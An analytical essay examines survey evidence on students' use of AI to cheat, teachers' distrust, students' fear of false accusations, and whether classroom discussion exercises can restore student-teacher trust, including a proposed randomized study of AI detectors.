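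Students describe their classmates very differently from themselves. Dartmouth (2026) surveyed a national sample of 1,003 college students in September 2026, asking about their peers first and then about their own behavior:

| Use of AI | Students who say they do it | Students who think their peers do it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding answers to problem sets | 11% | 49% |
| Pasting in AI text with little editing | 8% | 50% |

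The two columns may conflict less than they appear to. If 11 students in a class of 100 look up answers with AI, all 100 could correctly say that some of their peers do it. The gap could also arise because students overestimate how much others cheat, underreport their own cheating, or both. To show that students overestimate, researchers would need to ask them what share of their classmates they think look up answers with AI, and compare the average guess with a reliable measure of the real share.

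The same caution applies to Pew's 59%. If 10% of the students in a school of 1,000 use a chatbot to cheat once a week and the rest never do, there are 100 cases a week, and every student could reasonably say it happens "very often." Small's headline says that 60% of teens call AI cheating "normal" at their school. It is based on this question, but Pew didn't ask whether cheating was normal or how many students did it.

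The figure also depends on who is counted. Pew didn't ask the question of teens who were homeschooled or hadn't heard of chatbots, but included them in the total. Among teens who answered, 67% chose "somewhat often" or more. Among those who had used chatbots for schoolwork, 76% did. These users may know more about what other students do, or they may assume that others behave as they do. Of all teens, 15% said they weren't sure.

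Mistaken beliefs about classmates can still affect behavior. In the Dartmouth survey, 39% of college students felt they had to use AI because their peers did. A student who overestimates how many others copy answers may start copying to keep up, which would increase the actual amount of cheating.

### What students count as cheating

Schwartz and Diliberti asked students which uses of AI they considered cheating. Students were closely divided only on getting direct answers to homework, which 45% called cheating. Nearly 80% said it was not cheating to use AI to understand an assignment, 72% said the same about brainstorming, and 67% about looking up facts, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow*. Half answered "it depends" about using AI for writing, according to *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026), a University of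 Virginia summary of the results.

The 45% figure doesn't mean that the other 55% approve of copying answers, since some may also have thought it depended on the circumstances. As Prothero points out, RAND's report combines students from middle school to college on these questions, so the figure isn't specific to high schools. A 13-year-old doing a worksheet may view copying differently from a 25-year-old writing a term paper.

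About 44% of teens in one survey get answers from AI, and 45% of students in another call that cheating. The similarity is a coincidence, and it doesn't show how much the two groups overlap. Most students who get answers from AI could consider it cheating, or none of them could. Researchers could find out by asking the same students both questions and publishing how the answers overlap.

Michael Robb, head of research at Common Sense Media, suspects that many students don't think they are cheating when an adult would say they were. He says that schools may not have defined what counts as cheating and that "kids are just filling in the gaps themselves" (Prothero, 2026, *Are Teens Just Using AI to Cheat?*). Robb had watched his teenage son use ChatGPT on a math problem. The chatbot broke the problem into steps, but Robb couldn't tell whether it was giving his son the support he needed or just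 giving him the solution.

If Robb is right, a survey that asks students whether they have cheated will miss some misconduct even when everyone answers honestly. Common Sense Media's question avoids this problem by describing the act without using the word "cheat." Pew's question about classmates uses the word without defining it, so some teens may have been thinking of whole essays and others of help with an outline.

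### Rules that change from class to class

Whether using AI is cheating depends on what the teacher allowed as well as what the student did. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for three possible arguments before starting an essay, and does this for both history and English. The history teacher encourages it, but the English teacher wants students to find their own ideas. The student has broken the rules only in English, and may not know it if the English teacher never mentioned AI.

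Many students could make this mistake. Only about a third of the middle and high school students in the RAND survey said their school had a schoolwide rule on using AI for homework. The others said there was no rule, they didn't know of one, or it depended on the teacher. The last answer was more common among high school students than middle schoolers, and most college students gave it.

K-12 Dive adds that 7% of high schoolers and 9% of middle schoolers said their school permitted AI for homework. Most students didn't report a schoolwide rule of any kind, and where there isn't one, teachers might allow AI, ban it or never have mentioned it. The 7% figure therefore doesn't show that most of the roughly 60% of high schoolers who use AI are breaking the rules.

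Common Sense Media's respondents reported more permissive rules. A third said they were allowed to use AI and understood the rules, 23% said their school banned it, and 9% said there seemed to be no rules. The remaining 35% didn't know or understand the rules. The third who were allowed to use AI compares with 7% to 9% in RAND's survey, probably in large part because the two surveys offered different answers. RAND's students could say that the rule depended on the teacher. Common Sense Media asked about that separately, and 28% of teens said rules varied a lot from teacher to teacher, while 52% said most of their teachers had similar rules. RAND also asked only about homework.

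Some students probably use AI despite a ban, because the University of Southern California's *Schools Are Banning AI. Students Are Using It Anyway* reports that teens use AI for schoolwork regardless of school policy. These figures don't show how many, though. If 23% of teens attend schools that ban AI and 30% don't use it for schoolwork, every student under a ban could be among that 30%.

Common Sense Media also found that 44% of AI users had run into a block on a school network or device. Of those, 59% had switched to a personal device, or about 26% of all the users. Switching could be deliberate rule-breaking, or it could be a student going home and using a website that the school blocks on its laptops but has never told students to avoid.

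Only 44% of teens told Common Sense Media that a teacher had ever discussed when they should and shouldn't use AI. Education Week reports that unclear policies have left teachers unsure how to handle misuse. RAND's researchers recommend that principals and district leaders tell students explicitly which uses they allow. This would remove a common excuse for misuse, but it wouldn't stop students who copy knowing it's wrong.

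### Whether cheating has increased

Cheating was common before students had chatbots. Victor Lee and Denise Pope of Stanford have described surveys in which 60% to 70% of high school students reported at least one cheating behavior in the previous month. When the researchers repeated the questions in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the share was about the same or slightly lower. Chatbots may have changed how students cheated by then, but they did not seem to have increased the share who did.

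That finding is more than three years old and comes from a time when few students used AI. A year later, only 26% of teens told Pew they had used ChatGPT for schoolwork. The newer national surveys can't update the comparison because they cover AI and have no matching figures on cheating from before ChatGPT.

Suppose that 65 of a school's 100 students cheated before chatbots and still do, and that 30 students now cheat with AI. If all 30 were among the original 65, the total is still 65. If none of them were, it has risen to 95. The number who cheat with AI is the same in both cases, so it doesn't measure how much cheating AI has added.

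The share of students who cheat could also stay the same while the amount they cheat changes. A student who used to copy a few answers a month and now has a chatbot write every essay counts as one cheater in both cases. High school students spent less time on ALEKS word problems than before, which may reflect this kind of change, though permitted help would look the same as copying in the data.

If most students already broke a rule now and then, as the older Stanford figures indicate, the amount of cheating can't fully explain why teachers would be more suspicious today. It may matter as much that chatbots have made it harder to find out who cheated.

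### How much suspicion the figures justify

In a class of 30 that matched Common Sense Media's national results, about 21 students would use AI for schoolwork and 13 would sometimes get answers from it. About 5 would sometimes use those answers unchanged. Including students who rewrite the answers to sound like themselves would raise the total to between 7 and 12, depending on how many do both. A teacher would probably be right to assume that several students in the class hand in AI's work, but would more often be wrong to assume it of any particular student.

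Underreporting could change that. Students may hide misconduct even in an anonymous survey, and Pew reached its teens through their parents, who filled in part of the questionnaire themselves. There is some sign that the teens were candid anyway, since 64% said they used chatbots while only 51% of parents thought their teen did. But using a chatbot is easier to admit than copying from one. If half of all teens use AI's answers unchanged, only about one in three of them admitted it to Common Sense Media. Nobody has checked survey answers against students' work nationally, so underreporting that large remains possible. Students' beliefs about their classmates can't correct for it, because they may be too high and don't measure a share of students.

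The surveys also count students who use AI, but a teacher with a suspicious essay needs to know what share of essays are AI-written. If the 18% of students who use AI answers unchanged did so on every assignment, about 18% of submitted work would be AI-written. If they did so on one assignment in ten, the share would be under 2%. With the earlier example's 80% detection rate and 1% false positive rate, about 94% of flags would be correct in the first case and about 59% in the second. Common Sense Media didn't ask how often students used an answer unchanged, so its results can't show which case is closer to the truth.

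## Whether suspicion is what weakens the relationship

A teacher can be right about how many students copy from chatbots and still damage a class by treating everyone in it as a suspect. Tench and colleagues claim that such damage is now widespread and that "suspicion is eroding the student-teacher relationship that learning and connection depend on." National surveys have found a lot of distrust among teachers, a lot of worry among students, and many students who feel distant from their teachers, but they don't show that the distrust causes the distance. The distance could also have other causes. Students now take questions to chatbots that they might once have taken to a teacher, many object to teachers' own use of AI, and trust may have been falling before ChatGPT existed.

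### Teachers' distrust

The best-known figure is from *Up in the Air* (Dwyer and Laird, 2024), in which 52% of teachers agreed that generative AI had made them more distrustful of whether their students' work was actually theirs. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington digital rights nonprofit separate from Harvard's Center for Digital Thriving, surveyed 460 public school teachers in grades 6 to 12 in November and December 2023. A Brookings tip sheet wrongly dates the study to 2025.

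Some articles give a higher figure because they use an earlier survey. KTVZ's *ChatGPT is landing kids in the principal's office* reports that the nonprofit surveyed 1,005 teachers in August 2023, and nearly two-thirds said AI had made them "more distrustful." The fall to 52% is probably too large to be chance, but trust may not have recovered. The question is about a change, so a teacher who stopped trusting homework in early 2023 and still feels the same might no longer report being "more" distrustful.

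Distrust was more common among teachers in schools that banned generative AI (69%) than in schools that permitted it (48%). A ban could create suspicion by making every use an offense that teachers have to watch for. But teachers under bans were also more likely to say that students had used AI to write and submit a paper (42%, compared with 30%). More cheating may explain their greater distrust, and it may also be why some of their schools banned AI. The size of the gap is also uncertain because only about 115 of the 460 teachers worked under a ban.

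Among teachers who regularly used AI detectors, 72% knew of students who had gotten in trouble over AI, compared with 48% of other teachers. This comparison has a similar problem, because trouble with AI can lead teachers to start using a detector.

One of Dwyer and Laird's findings comes closer to showing that suspicion itself does harm. Four in ten teachers agreed that a student had gotten in trouble for how they reacted when an adult at the school confronted them about AI. An honest student who loses their temper over a false accusation could therefore end up with a disciplinary record. The figure doesn't show how many students this happened to, since dozens of teachers in a large school could know about the same argument. Only 28% of the teachers had received guidance on what to do when they suspected misuse, and the lack of guidance probably made these confrontations worse.

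Suspicion also takes time. Brookings argues that the more class time teachers spend detecting cheating, the less they have for teaching, and that this hurts their relationships with students. If a teacher with five classes had doubts about three essays in each and spent ten minutes checking every one, that would take two and a half hours per assignment, which the teacher could have spent writing comments or meeting students. Losing that time could weaken the relationship even if students never learned of the teacher's doubts.

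In a June 2026 poll for NPR, 59% of teachers said AI tools were fraying trust between them and their students, K-12 Dive reports. This supports Tench and colleagues more directly than the earlier question about students' work, because it concerns the relationship itself. But it is the teachers' own view, and it doesn't show whether suspicion or cheating weakened that trust. In the same poll, 55% of teachers said students were using AI mostly as a shortcut to avoid doing more schoolwork. A teacher who believes that might reasonably say that students broke the trust.

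### Students' fear of accusation

RAND surveyed students, parents, teachers, principals and district leaders during the 2024–25 school year. More than 16,000 people took part, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025). Half of the students worried about being falsely accused of cheating with AI, eSchool News reported in *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* (2026). RAND also found that about one in six had been accused or knew someone who had.

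Worry was therefore about three times as common as any contact with an accusation, including hearing about one secondhand. Accusations must be rarer still, because several students can know about the same one. If a teacher accuses one student in a grade of 120 and 19 friends hear about it, 20 students, or one in six, could truthfully report contact with an accusation. A few accusations in a school could frighten many students, which fits the report's account of students who hold back good work even though no one has accused them.

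In RAND's December 2025 survey, 64% of high school students worried about being accused of cheating with AI, Prothero reports. This doesn't show that fear had risen from the earlier 50%, because that figure included younger students, who worry less, and covered only *false* accusations. The 64% may include many students who do copy from a chatbot and so have good reason to worry.

Prothero links high school students' greater worry to teachers checking for AI use, which high schoolers were more likely than middle schoolers to report. Rules that vary from teacher to teacher may add to the fear by leaving students unsure what counts as cheating. A student who isn't sure whether a grammar checker is allowed can fear an accusation even from a trusting teacher. In the earlier RAND survey, only 34% of teachers reported a policy on AI and academic integrity, and more than 80% of students said their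 teachers hadn't explicitly taught them how to use AI for schoolwork.

The answers to RAND's questions about accusations are the best survey evidence from students for the report's explanation, because they show that many students expect suspicion. They don't show whether the worried students trust their teachers less, ask them fewer questions or learn less from them.

### Feeling less connected

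The Center for Democracy and Technology surveyed 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12 between June and August 2025 for *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025). Half agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher.

*Hand in Hand* reports that 50% of all students felt less connected. Its higher figures apply only to particular groups. Among students who said their school used AI in many ways, 56% felt less connected. Among students with an IEP or a 504 plan, which set out support for students with disabilities, the figure was 57%, compared with 46% of other students.

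The statement that students agreed with is about AI in class and doesn't mention suspicion. In class, the teacher has often chosen the software and nobody is hiding anything. A student who spends a lesson working with a chatbot talks less to the teacher, and could feel more distant even if they trusted each other completely. The finding therefore supports the view that AI weakens the relationship by taking the teacher's place.

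Laird and colleagues also asked students whether they would rather work with AI than with a teacher when they didn't understand something, and compared students by how many of six uses of AI they had seen in class.

| Students who agreed | 0–1 uses in class | 2–3 uses | 4–6 uses | All students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI in class makes them feel less connected to their teacher | 46% | 48% | 56% | 50% |
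| They would rather work with AI than a teacher when confused | 25% | 38% | 52% | 38% |

Students who saw the most AI in class were twice as likely to prefer AI over teachers as those who saw the least. We would expect this if students were taking their questions to chatbots instead of teachers. But students who prefer AI may not actually do this, and suspicion could be part of why they prefer it. Laird and colleagues didn't ask students why they preferred AI.

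Feelings of disconnection varied much less with the amount of AI in class. Even among students who saw one use of AI or none, 46% said using it made them feel less connected. Many of them must have had little experience of AI in lessons, so they were probably expressing a general view of the technology. If so, the 50% figure measures students' opinion of AI as well as changes in their relationships with teachers.

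Some students may also be more likely than others to say yes to survey questions, whatever the subject. Those who reported the most uses of AI in class gave more positive answers on very different subjects. 32% said that they or a friend had used AI to have a romantic relationship, compared with 9% of those who reported the fewest uses. An AI grading tool seems unlikely to cause that difference. The same tendency may explain part of the pattern in the table.

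### Teachers' own use of AI

Students can also lose respect for a teacher who uses AI. In *Hand in Hand*, 49% of students and 50% of parents agreed that a teacher who uses AI in class is not really doing their job. Support among American adults for teachers using AI to prepare lesson plans also fell from 62% to 49% in a year, according to a June 2025 poll that Education Week covered.

*The professors are using ChatGPT, and some students aren't happy about it* (Hill, 2025) describes a dispute at Northeastern University in Boston that shows what students object to. In February 2025, Ella Stapleton, a senior, found an instruction to ChatGPT in the lecture notes for a business course: "expand on all areas. Be more detailed and specific." She also found garbled text, misspellings and pictures of office workers with extra body parts in the professor's slides. The syllabus banned students from unauthorized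 use of AI. "He's telling us not to use it, and then he's using it himself," she told the New York Times.

Stapleton filed a formal complaint about the undisclosed AI use and other aspects of the professor's teaching, and asked for her tuition for the course back, more than $8,000. The university refused in May, the day after her graduation ceremony. Her professor, Rick Arrowood, an adjunct who had taught for nearly two decades, had put his existing materials through ChatGPT and two other AI tools to give them "a fresh look." He said he had posted the results online for students to review but hadn't used them in class, where he preferred discussion. He regretted not checking them more closely and concluded that professors should tell students when and how they use AI.

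Northeastern now requires people to credit AI systems they use and to check the output. The Huntington News' *Northeastern AI policies under spotlight after viral New York Times article* reports that the policy was last revised on March 31, which was after Stapleton had found the notes.

The complaint resembles the two-way suspicion in the report, but Stapleton had proof. She objected to what Arrowood had done, to his not disclosing it, and to paying for it. Careful editing, unlike a conversation about trust, would have fixed the slides. Disclosure might have answered the charge of hypocrisy, although experiments suggest that disclosing AI use can have drawbacks of its own.

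Marie, another student in Hill's article, had an experience closer to suspicion. She got an A on an essay for an online anthropology course at Southern New Hampshire University, then saw that her professor had accidentally posted an exchange with ChatGPT. The professor had given the chatbot a grading rubric and asked for some "really nice feedback." Marie concluded that nobody had read her essay. She confronted the professor, who said that she did read students' essays and used ChatGPT only as a guide, which the university allowed. Marie had no way to check this, just as a teacher often can't check a student's account of an essay. After a second professor seemed to use ChatGPT for feedback, Marie transferred to another university.

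Students in these disputes use a form of AI-dar on their teachers. Hill describes them searching course materials for words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "crucial" and "delve." Some professors told her they didn't disclose their AI use because students were skeptical of it. Students who hide harmless uses of AI from teachers react in much the same way.

Both cases come from universities, where students pay tuition and many instructors are part-time, so they are a weak guide to how a ninth grader sees a teacher. Teachers' use of AI could also help the relationship. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which 59% of K-12 educators had used AI tools in the previous school year. Of those, 64% said it had freed up time for the parts of the job that mattered most to them, which is about 38% of all educators. More than half of the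 teachers in *Hand in Hand* agreed that AI gives teachers more time to interact directly with students, but neither survey measured whether the students noticed.

### Trust before chatbots

If trust was already falling when ChatGPT arrived, people may be blaming AI for an older problem. Ipsos (2026), which ran the poll for NPR, asked teachers whether trust between teachers and students had improved, worsened or stayed the same over the previous ten years, more than six of which came before ChatGPT. Only 12% said it had improved. But the answers don't show when any decline happened, and Ipsos hadn't asked the question in its 2023 poll of teachers, so there is no earlier result for comparison.

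*Loss of Institutional Trust Among Racial and Ethnic Minority Adolescents*, a 2017 study by the psychologist David Yeager and colleagues, provides better evidence. They surveyed 277 White and African American middle schoolers in the United States twice a year from sixth to eighth grade. As African American students became more aware of racial bias in how their school disciplined students, they lost trust in the school. By seventh grade, they trusted it much less than White students did. Students who had lost trust by that point went on to have more disciplinary trouble and were less likely to enroll in a four-year college.

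None of these students had a chatbot, so adolescents can lose trust in school without AI. If today's students trust school less at 16 than they did at 11, technology might have little to do with it. But the study makes the report's explanation more plausible, because it links the loss of trust to unfair treatment by adults. A false accusation of cheating is also unfair treatment. However, Yeager and colleagues studied racial bias, which a student may experience in many classes and for years, and a dispute over one essay may have a much smaller effect.

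### How much trust affects learning

Yeager and colleagues had also run an experiment, which is the strongest evidence in this literature that trust affects what students do. Seventh graders wrote essays, and their teachers marked them with critical comments as usual. The researchers then attached one of two notes to each essay at random. One said that the teacher had high expectations and knew the student could reach them. The other was neutral and said that the comments were there to give feedback. Among African American students, the encouraging note raised the share who chose to revise their essays from less than 20% to about 70%. In the 2017 study, African American students who had received such notes later had better discipline records in eighth grade and were more likely to enroll in college.

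Because the note was randomly assigned, either it or chance caused the difference. But the first of these experiments involved fewer than 50 students, so the true effect could be much smaller than the one observed. The note also raised trust above its usual level. To weaken the relationship, suspicion of AI use would have to lower trust, and the two effects needn't be the same size.

The standard reference on student-teacher relationships in general is a 2011 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, by Debora Roorda and colleagues. It combined 99 studies of students from preschool to high school. Most of these studies measured how warm or how full of conflict a relationship was, which is related to trust but isn't the same thing. Positive relationships had a correlation of about 0.16 with achievement, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one, and between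 0.3 and 0.4 with engagement, which includes effort and participation. These correlations were generally stronger in higher grades, which makes them more relevant to the teenagers in the Harvard study.

A rough calculation shows what these correlations could mean for suspicion:

predicted change in achievement = correlation × change in the relationship

Both changes are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students differ. Suppose suspicion worsens the typical relationship in a class by 0.3 standard deviations. The predicted loss of achievement is 0.16 × 0.3, or about 0.05 standard deviations. On a test with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, that is about 5 points. The predicted loss of engagement is about twice as large. A public accusation might damage a student's relationship with the teacher far more and lead to greater losses.

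Even 5 points is probably too high an estimate of how much relationships affect achievement, because the correlation is unlikely to be entirely causal. Students who do well are easier to get along with, and a supportive family can help a child both at school and with adults. These figures make it hard to argue from test scores alone that a mild, general distrust does more damage than having a chatbot do the work, though they don't prove that suspicion is harmless. The case for the report is stronger if engagement and connection matter in themselves.

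Research on trust in education often begins with Anthony Bryk and Barbara Schneider's *Trust in Schools* (2002), a study of Chicago elementary schools in the 1990s. Bryk and Schneider argue that what they call relational trust depends on how people judge one another's respect, competence, integrity, and personal regard, meaning a willingness to go beyond the formal duties of a role. In disputes over AI, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating doubts the student's integrity. A student who thinks a chatbot graded an essay may doubt the teacher's personal regard, and reassuring the student that the grade was accurate wouldn't address that doubt.

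Bryk and Schneider found that schools with strong trust in 1994 had about a one in two chance of being among those whose reading and math results improved most. For schools with very weak trust, the chance was about one in seven. Schools where trust stayed weak through 1997 had almost no chance of improving. These are correlations between schools. Rising test scores can make a staff trust its principal more, and a good principal can raise both scores and trust. Bryk and Schneider also measured trust mainly among adults, through teachers' views of their colleagues, principals and students' parents, so their results offer little direct evidence about what happens when an English teacher doubts a tenth grader's essay.

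### A study that could isolate suspicion

To separate suspicion from the other explanations, researchers would need classes in which students had the same access to chatbots but teachers had different reasons to be suspicious. Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classes in Turkey to different AI software, and researchers could use a similar design to study detection.

The researchers might recruit about 80 English teachers, with one class each, and sort the classes into sets of three that are alike in grade, school type and students' past results. They would then assign the classes in each set at random:

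| Group | How the teacher handles essays |
|---|---|
| Detector | Students write at home, and the teacher tells them that every essay goes through an AI detector |
| No detector | Students write at home, and the teacher doesn't use a detector |
| Supervised | Students write graded essays in class, where the teacher can see them work |

All three groups would have the same assignments and AI rules. In the first weeks of the year, before the first essay, students would say how much they trusted the teacher, whether they thought the teacher would believe them in a dispute, and how comfortable they felt asking for help. Teachers would say how much they trusted their students. Everyone would answer the same questions again in winter and at the end of the year.

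The effect of detection on trust would be

effect = (change in trust with a detector) − (change in trust without one)

Suppose trust starts at 3.8 on a five-point scale in both groups, then falls to 3.5 with the detector and 3.7 without it. The detector's effect is the difference between the two changes, or −0.2 points. The shared fall of 0.1 could come from chatbots, students getting older, or the ordinary strains of a school year. If trust fell by the same amount in every group, including the supervised one, suspicion about essays would probably not be the main cause.

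A detector doesn't necessarily increase suspicion. A teacher who sees that an accurate detector has cleared 24 out of 25 essays may trust the class more. The researchers would need the teachers' answers to check whether the detector made them more or less suspicious. Students who knew about the detector might also use chatbots less and so ask the teacher more questions. To account for this, the researchers would need to record how often students asked for help and survey them about their AI use, with a promise that teachers wouldn't see the answers.

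The same study could test whether the detector makes students write below their ability. Each student would write one extra essay under supervision for readers outside the school, who would not know the student's group. If students are holding back, their home essays should become plainer over the year while these extra essays do not. A supervised test at the end would show whether any of this affected learning.

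The study needs so many classes because students with the same teacher tend to give similar answers. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need about 392 students in each group if every student's answer were independent. The number has to be multiplied by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of students in a class and ρ is the share of the variation in trust that lies between classes. With 25 students and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 3.4, which gives about 1,330 students, or 54 classes, per group. If the answers from the start of the year explained half of the later variation in trust, about 27 classes per group would be enough.

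Letting a randomly assigned detector decide who gets punished would raise an ethical problem. The researchers could require that a flag lead only to a conversation, with no penalty based on the software. That would be fairer to students, but the consequences of detection would be milder than they are in some schools, so the results might understate the harm.

If schools refused random assignment, researchers could follow matched classes in schools that had already chosen whether to use detectors. This would be cheaper but less convincing, because schools may adopt detectors when they already have more cheating or less trust, as with the bans in Dwyer and Laird's survey. Measuring trust beforehand would show whether it started at a different level in schools with detectors, but not whether it was already falling faster there.

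## Whether classroom conversations can restore trust

Tench and colleagues want teachers to respond to mutual suspicion by talking with their students about AI. They think teachers already have the necessary skills, such as asking good questions and helping a young person reflect on a choice, and don't need to become AI experts first. Fowler, in *AI isn't just doing students' homework. It's doing their thinking*, reports that 73% of teens in the Common Sense Media survey had never talked to a teacher about what AI is and how it works. Lydia Bach, the twelfth grader who discussed the report on television, told ABC News that she has "a lot more faith in teachers" who discuss things openly than in those who shut students down.

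### The three mindshifts

The report recommends three changes of attitude, or "mindshifts," that are meant to turn a teacher from a referee into a coach.

- **From assuming to asking.** Tench told Ofgang that teachers should find out what students actually do with AI before concluding that they use it for everything. A teacher puzzled by a paragraph might ask how the student got from their notes to that conclusion. This works less well if the teacher asks only the students they already suspect, who will soon notice.
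- **From technology-centered to student-centered.** The teacher begins with a student's values, strengths, vulnerabilities and pressures. If a student has been using a chatbot every night, the teacher would want to know whether the course is moving too fast before discussing the software.
- **From "us versus them" to "us and them."** The teacher treats AI as a difficulty that adults and students share. This could include admitting to being unsure about it.

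All three come from a course that the Center for Digital Thriving sells to educators. The first edition cost $129 and took about six hours (Center for Digital Thriving, 2025). The current edition takes 12 hours and covers eight mindshifts, with discounts for groups and help for people who can't afford it. The classroom plays are free, and the course guides educators in using them.

### The five plays

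Each play addresses one problem, and teachers can use it alone or as part of a sequence.

| Play | Problem | What students do | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find Your Feet | Students make choices about AI that feel compromised | Choose their most important values and connect them to questions that can guide their AI use | At the start of a year, course or unit, or when a class needs a reset |
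| Scout the Field | Students hide their AI use | Name the pressures to hide it and look for patterns | Early, as a warm-up for other plays |
| Align on the Line | Many uses fall in a gray area and the rules are unclear | List possible uses, place them on a scale and agree on a limit | Before a unit or assignment, or after one goes badly |
| Watch the Replay | Moments with AI pass too quickly for reflection | Map one experience and plan what to do next time | Anytime, especially after Find Your Feet or Scout the Field |
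| Name the Game | People lack words for how AI affects them | Invent and define new terms | Anytime |

Find Your Feet begins with a set of values such as creativity, justice and independence. Following the Center for Digital Thriving's *Values Bridge*, students pick up to three that matter most to them now and draw lines from those to any of seven ethical questions. The questions include whether they would still do something if everyone in their community knew, and what could happen if everybody did it. Students then discuss in pairs whether they ask themselves the same questions when they use AI.

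The exercise Scout the Field uses the term "secret cyborg" for a person who uses AI and hides it. The Center for Digital Thriving takes the term from Ethan Mollick, a writer and business professor. Students write down when or why people feel pressure to hide AI use, post their answers on a wall, and put stickers on the ones that resonate with them. A teacher can also collect answers anonymously online, or ask when students feel pressure to use AI against their wishes. The Center's *Making AI Pressures Visible* warns that students may have private reasons for using AI, such as a learning difference. It also tells teachers not to use the exercise to catch rule-breakers, and says that leaving students more ashamed would be counterproductive.

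In Watch the Replay, students choose a time when using AI felt complicated and draw their emotions during it as a line on folded paper. They mark the points where they made a decision, discuss one moment with classmates, and write a rule for next time. In the Center for Digital Thriving's *Map a Moment*, the rule names an exact situation and one specific action the student will take when it happens. A student might write, "When I'm stuck at 11 p.m., I will email my teacher before I open a chatbot."

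Name the Game is the only play with a minute-by-minute plan. The Center for Digital Thriving's *AI to Z* (2026) recommends at least 30 minutes and ideally 60. Students look at sample terms such as "chatplomacy" (using AI to soften the tone of a message), invent their own on index cards, exchange them in pairs, and discuss them as a class. The Center used this exercise with educators, young people, researchers and technologists to develop new terms for the report, including "AI-dar" and "two-way suspicion."

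The guides to the other four plays date from 2025, so the Center had designed most of the remedy before it interviewed students in spring 2026. This doesn't make the plays less useful.

### Align on the Line with a history essay

Suppose a tenth-grade history teacher assigns a 1,200-word essay on why the United States entered the First World War in 1917 and wants students to build an argument from four primary sources. To use Align on the Line, the class first lists what someone *could* do with AI on this essay, so that nobody has to admit to anything.

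The Center for Digital Thriving's *Align on the Line* recommends discussing 8 to 12 uses of AI. Each student places every use in one of five categories: "Totally Fine," "Mostly OK," "Not Really Sure," "Feels Sketchy" or "Crosses a Line." Students compare their answers in pairs and then as a class. The results below are invented. They cover six uses, which are enough to show the method, and combine the two categories at each end of the scale.

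| Possible use of AI | Where most students place it | Rule after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a hard passage in a 1917 speech | Acceptable | Allowed |
| Pointing out spelling and grammar errors | Acceptable | Allowed, if the student makes the corrections |
| Suggesting an argument before the student has one | Unclear | Not allowed |
| Criticizing a complete draft | Unclear | Allowed, if the student hands in the comments |
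| Rewriting paragraphs to make them read better | Unclear | Not allowed |
| Writing the essay | Unacceptable | Not allowed |

Some students compare an argument suggested by AI to advice from an older sibling. The teacher replies that the essay is mainly meant to teach students to choose an argument, and most of the class accepts this. A student who is still learning English wants to let AI rewrite paragraphs so that readers can see the ideas more clearly. The teacher overrules the request because the writing is also being graded, but offers to read that student's draft early. The Center lets teachers veto a class decision and advises them to explain why.

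The teacher then posts the rule where students can see it while they work:

> AI may explain the sources, point out errors and criticize a complete draft. The argument and every sentence must be your own. Hand in any comments AI gave you.

Students who would have guessed at the limits on AI use now know them. The teacher has also learned that many students saw nothing clearly wrong with using an argument suggested by AI, so some earlier essays that seemed dishonest may have been the result of a misunderstanding.

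The rule applies only to this essay. An English teacher may reach a different one, and the Center tells teachers to remind students that norms can vary between classes. Align on the Line therefore makes each teacher's rules clearer, but not more alike. If all of a student's teachers used it for every major assignment, the student could have more rules to remember. It also gives the history teacher no new way to find out whether a chatbot suggested an argument at home.

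### Evidence that the plays work

The Center labels all five guides a "beta version," and they include no test results on whether the plays increase trust, reduce hidden AI use or improve learning. The Center for Digital Thriving's *8 Mindshifts for Teaching Digital Well-being* offers testimonials for the course from educators who liked the material, but no data on their students. The plays may still work, since their design has a sensible rationale and teachers and young people helped develop them, but a school that adopts them now is relying on that reasoning.

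The classroom study of AI detectors outlined earlier could test the plays by adding two groups. Teachers in one group would use the plays, while teachers in the other would spend the same amount of time on an ordinary class discussion. Researchers would need the second group to tell whether the values cards and the mapping made a difference, because students may trust a teacher more after any long conversation in which the teacher listens.

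### Empathy and discipline

The best experimental comparison for the mindshifts is a short online exercise about discipline, which Jason Okonofua, David Paunesku and Gregory Walton tested in five California middle schools and published in 2016. Teachers spent 45 to 70 minutes reading stories about understanding the perspective of students who misbehave and keeping a good relationship with them, then writing about how they do this themselves. Among 1,682 students, the exercise reduced the share suspended during the year by 4.8 percentage points, but the researchers had randomly assigned only 31 teachers.

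Okonofua, Goyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 66 math teachers and 5,822 students in a large district in the southeastern United States (*A scalable empathic-mindset intervention reduces group disparities in school suspensions*, 2022).

| Comparison | Estimated reduction in suspensions | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible teachers, including some who were not randomly assigned | 3.1 points | 0.0 to 6.1 |
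| Randomly assigned teachers only | 2.4 points | −0.7 to 5.5 |

The second row reports the purer experiment, and its range includes the possibility of no effect. The evidence that the exercise reduces suspensions overall is therefore weaker than the 2016 result suggested. The larger study did find that the exercise narrowed the racial gap in suspensions from 10.6 to 5.9 percentage points, a comparison the researchers had planned. Reductions also lasted into the following year, when students had different teachers.

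Okonofua and colleagues describe a cycle in which teachers and students come to expect the worst of each other, much like the one in the Harvard report. Their results make it plausible that changing a teacher's approach can interrupt such a cycle. They also have some evidence that students behaved better and that teachers weren't just becoming more lenient. In the one school in the first trial that recorded who made discipline referrals, teachers in the experiment made only 7.4% of them. Students' risk of suspension fell even when the researchers left those referrals out.

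However, suspensions don't measure trust, and the exercise dealt with misbehavior that adults had usually seen. A teacher who sees a student shout across the room knows who did it and can concentrate on why, but a teacher with a suspicious essay doesn't know whether the student did anything wrong. Empathy might help that teacher talk to the student without causing a fight, but the teacher still won't know who wrote the essay.

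### Explaining criticism

In *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust*, Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2014) tried to restore trust itself. In the first of three experiments, a note about high standards made African American seventh graders much more likely to revise an essay. In the second, a similar note improved the quality of students' final drafts. Among the African American students who had mistrusted school most, trust declined over two years in the comparison group but not among those who received the note. In the third, the researchers taught students at a low-income high school to see criticism as a sign of their teachers' high standards and belief in them, and African American students' grades rose.

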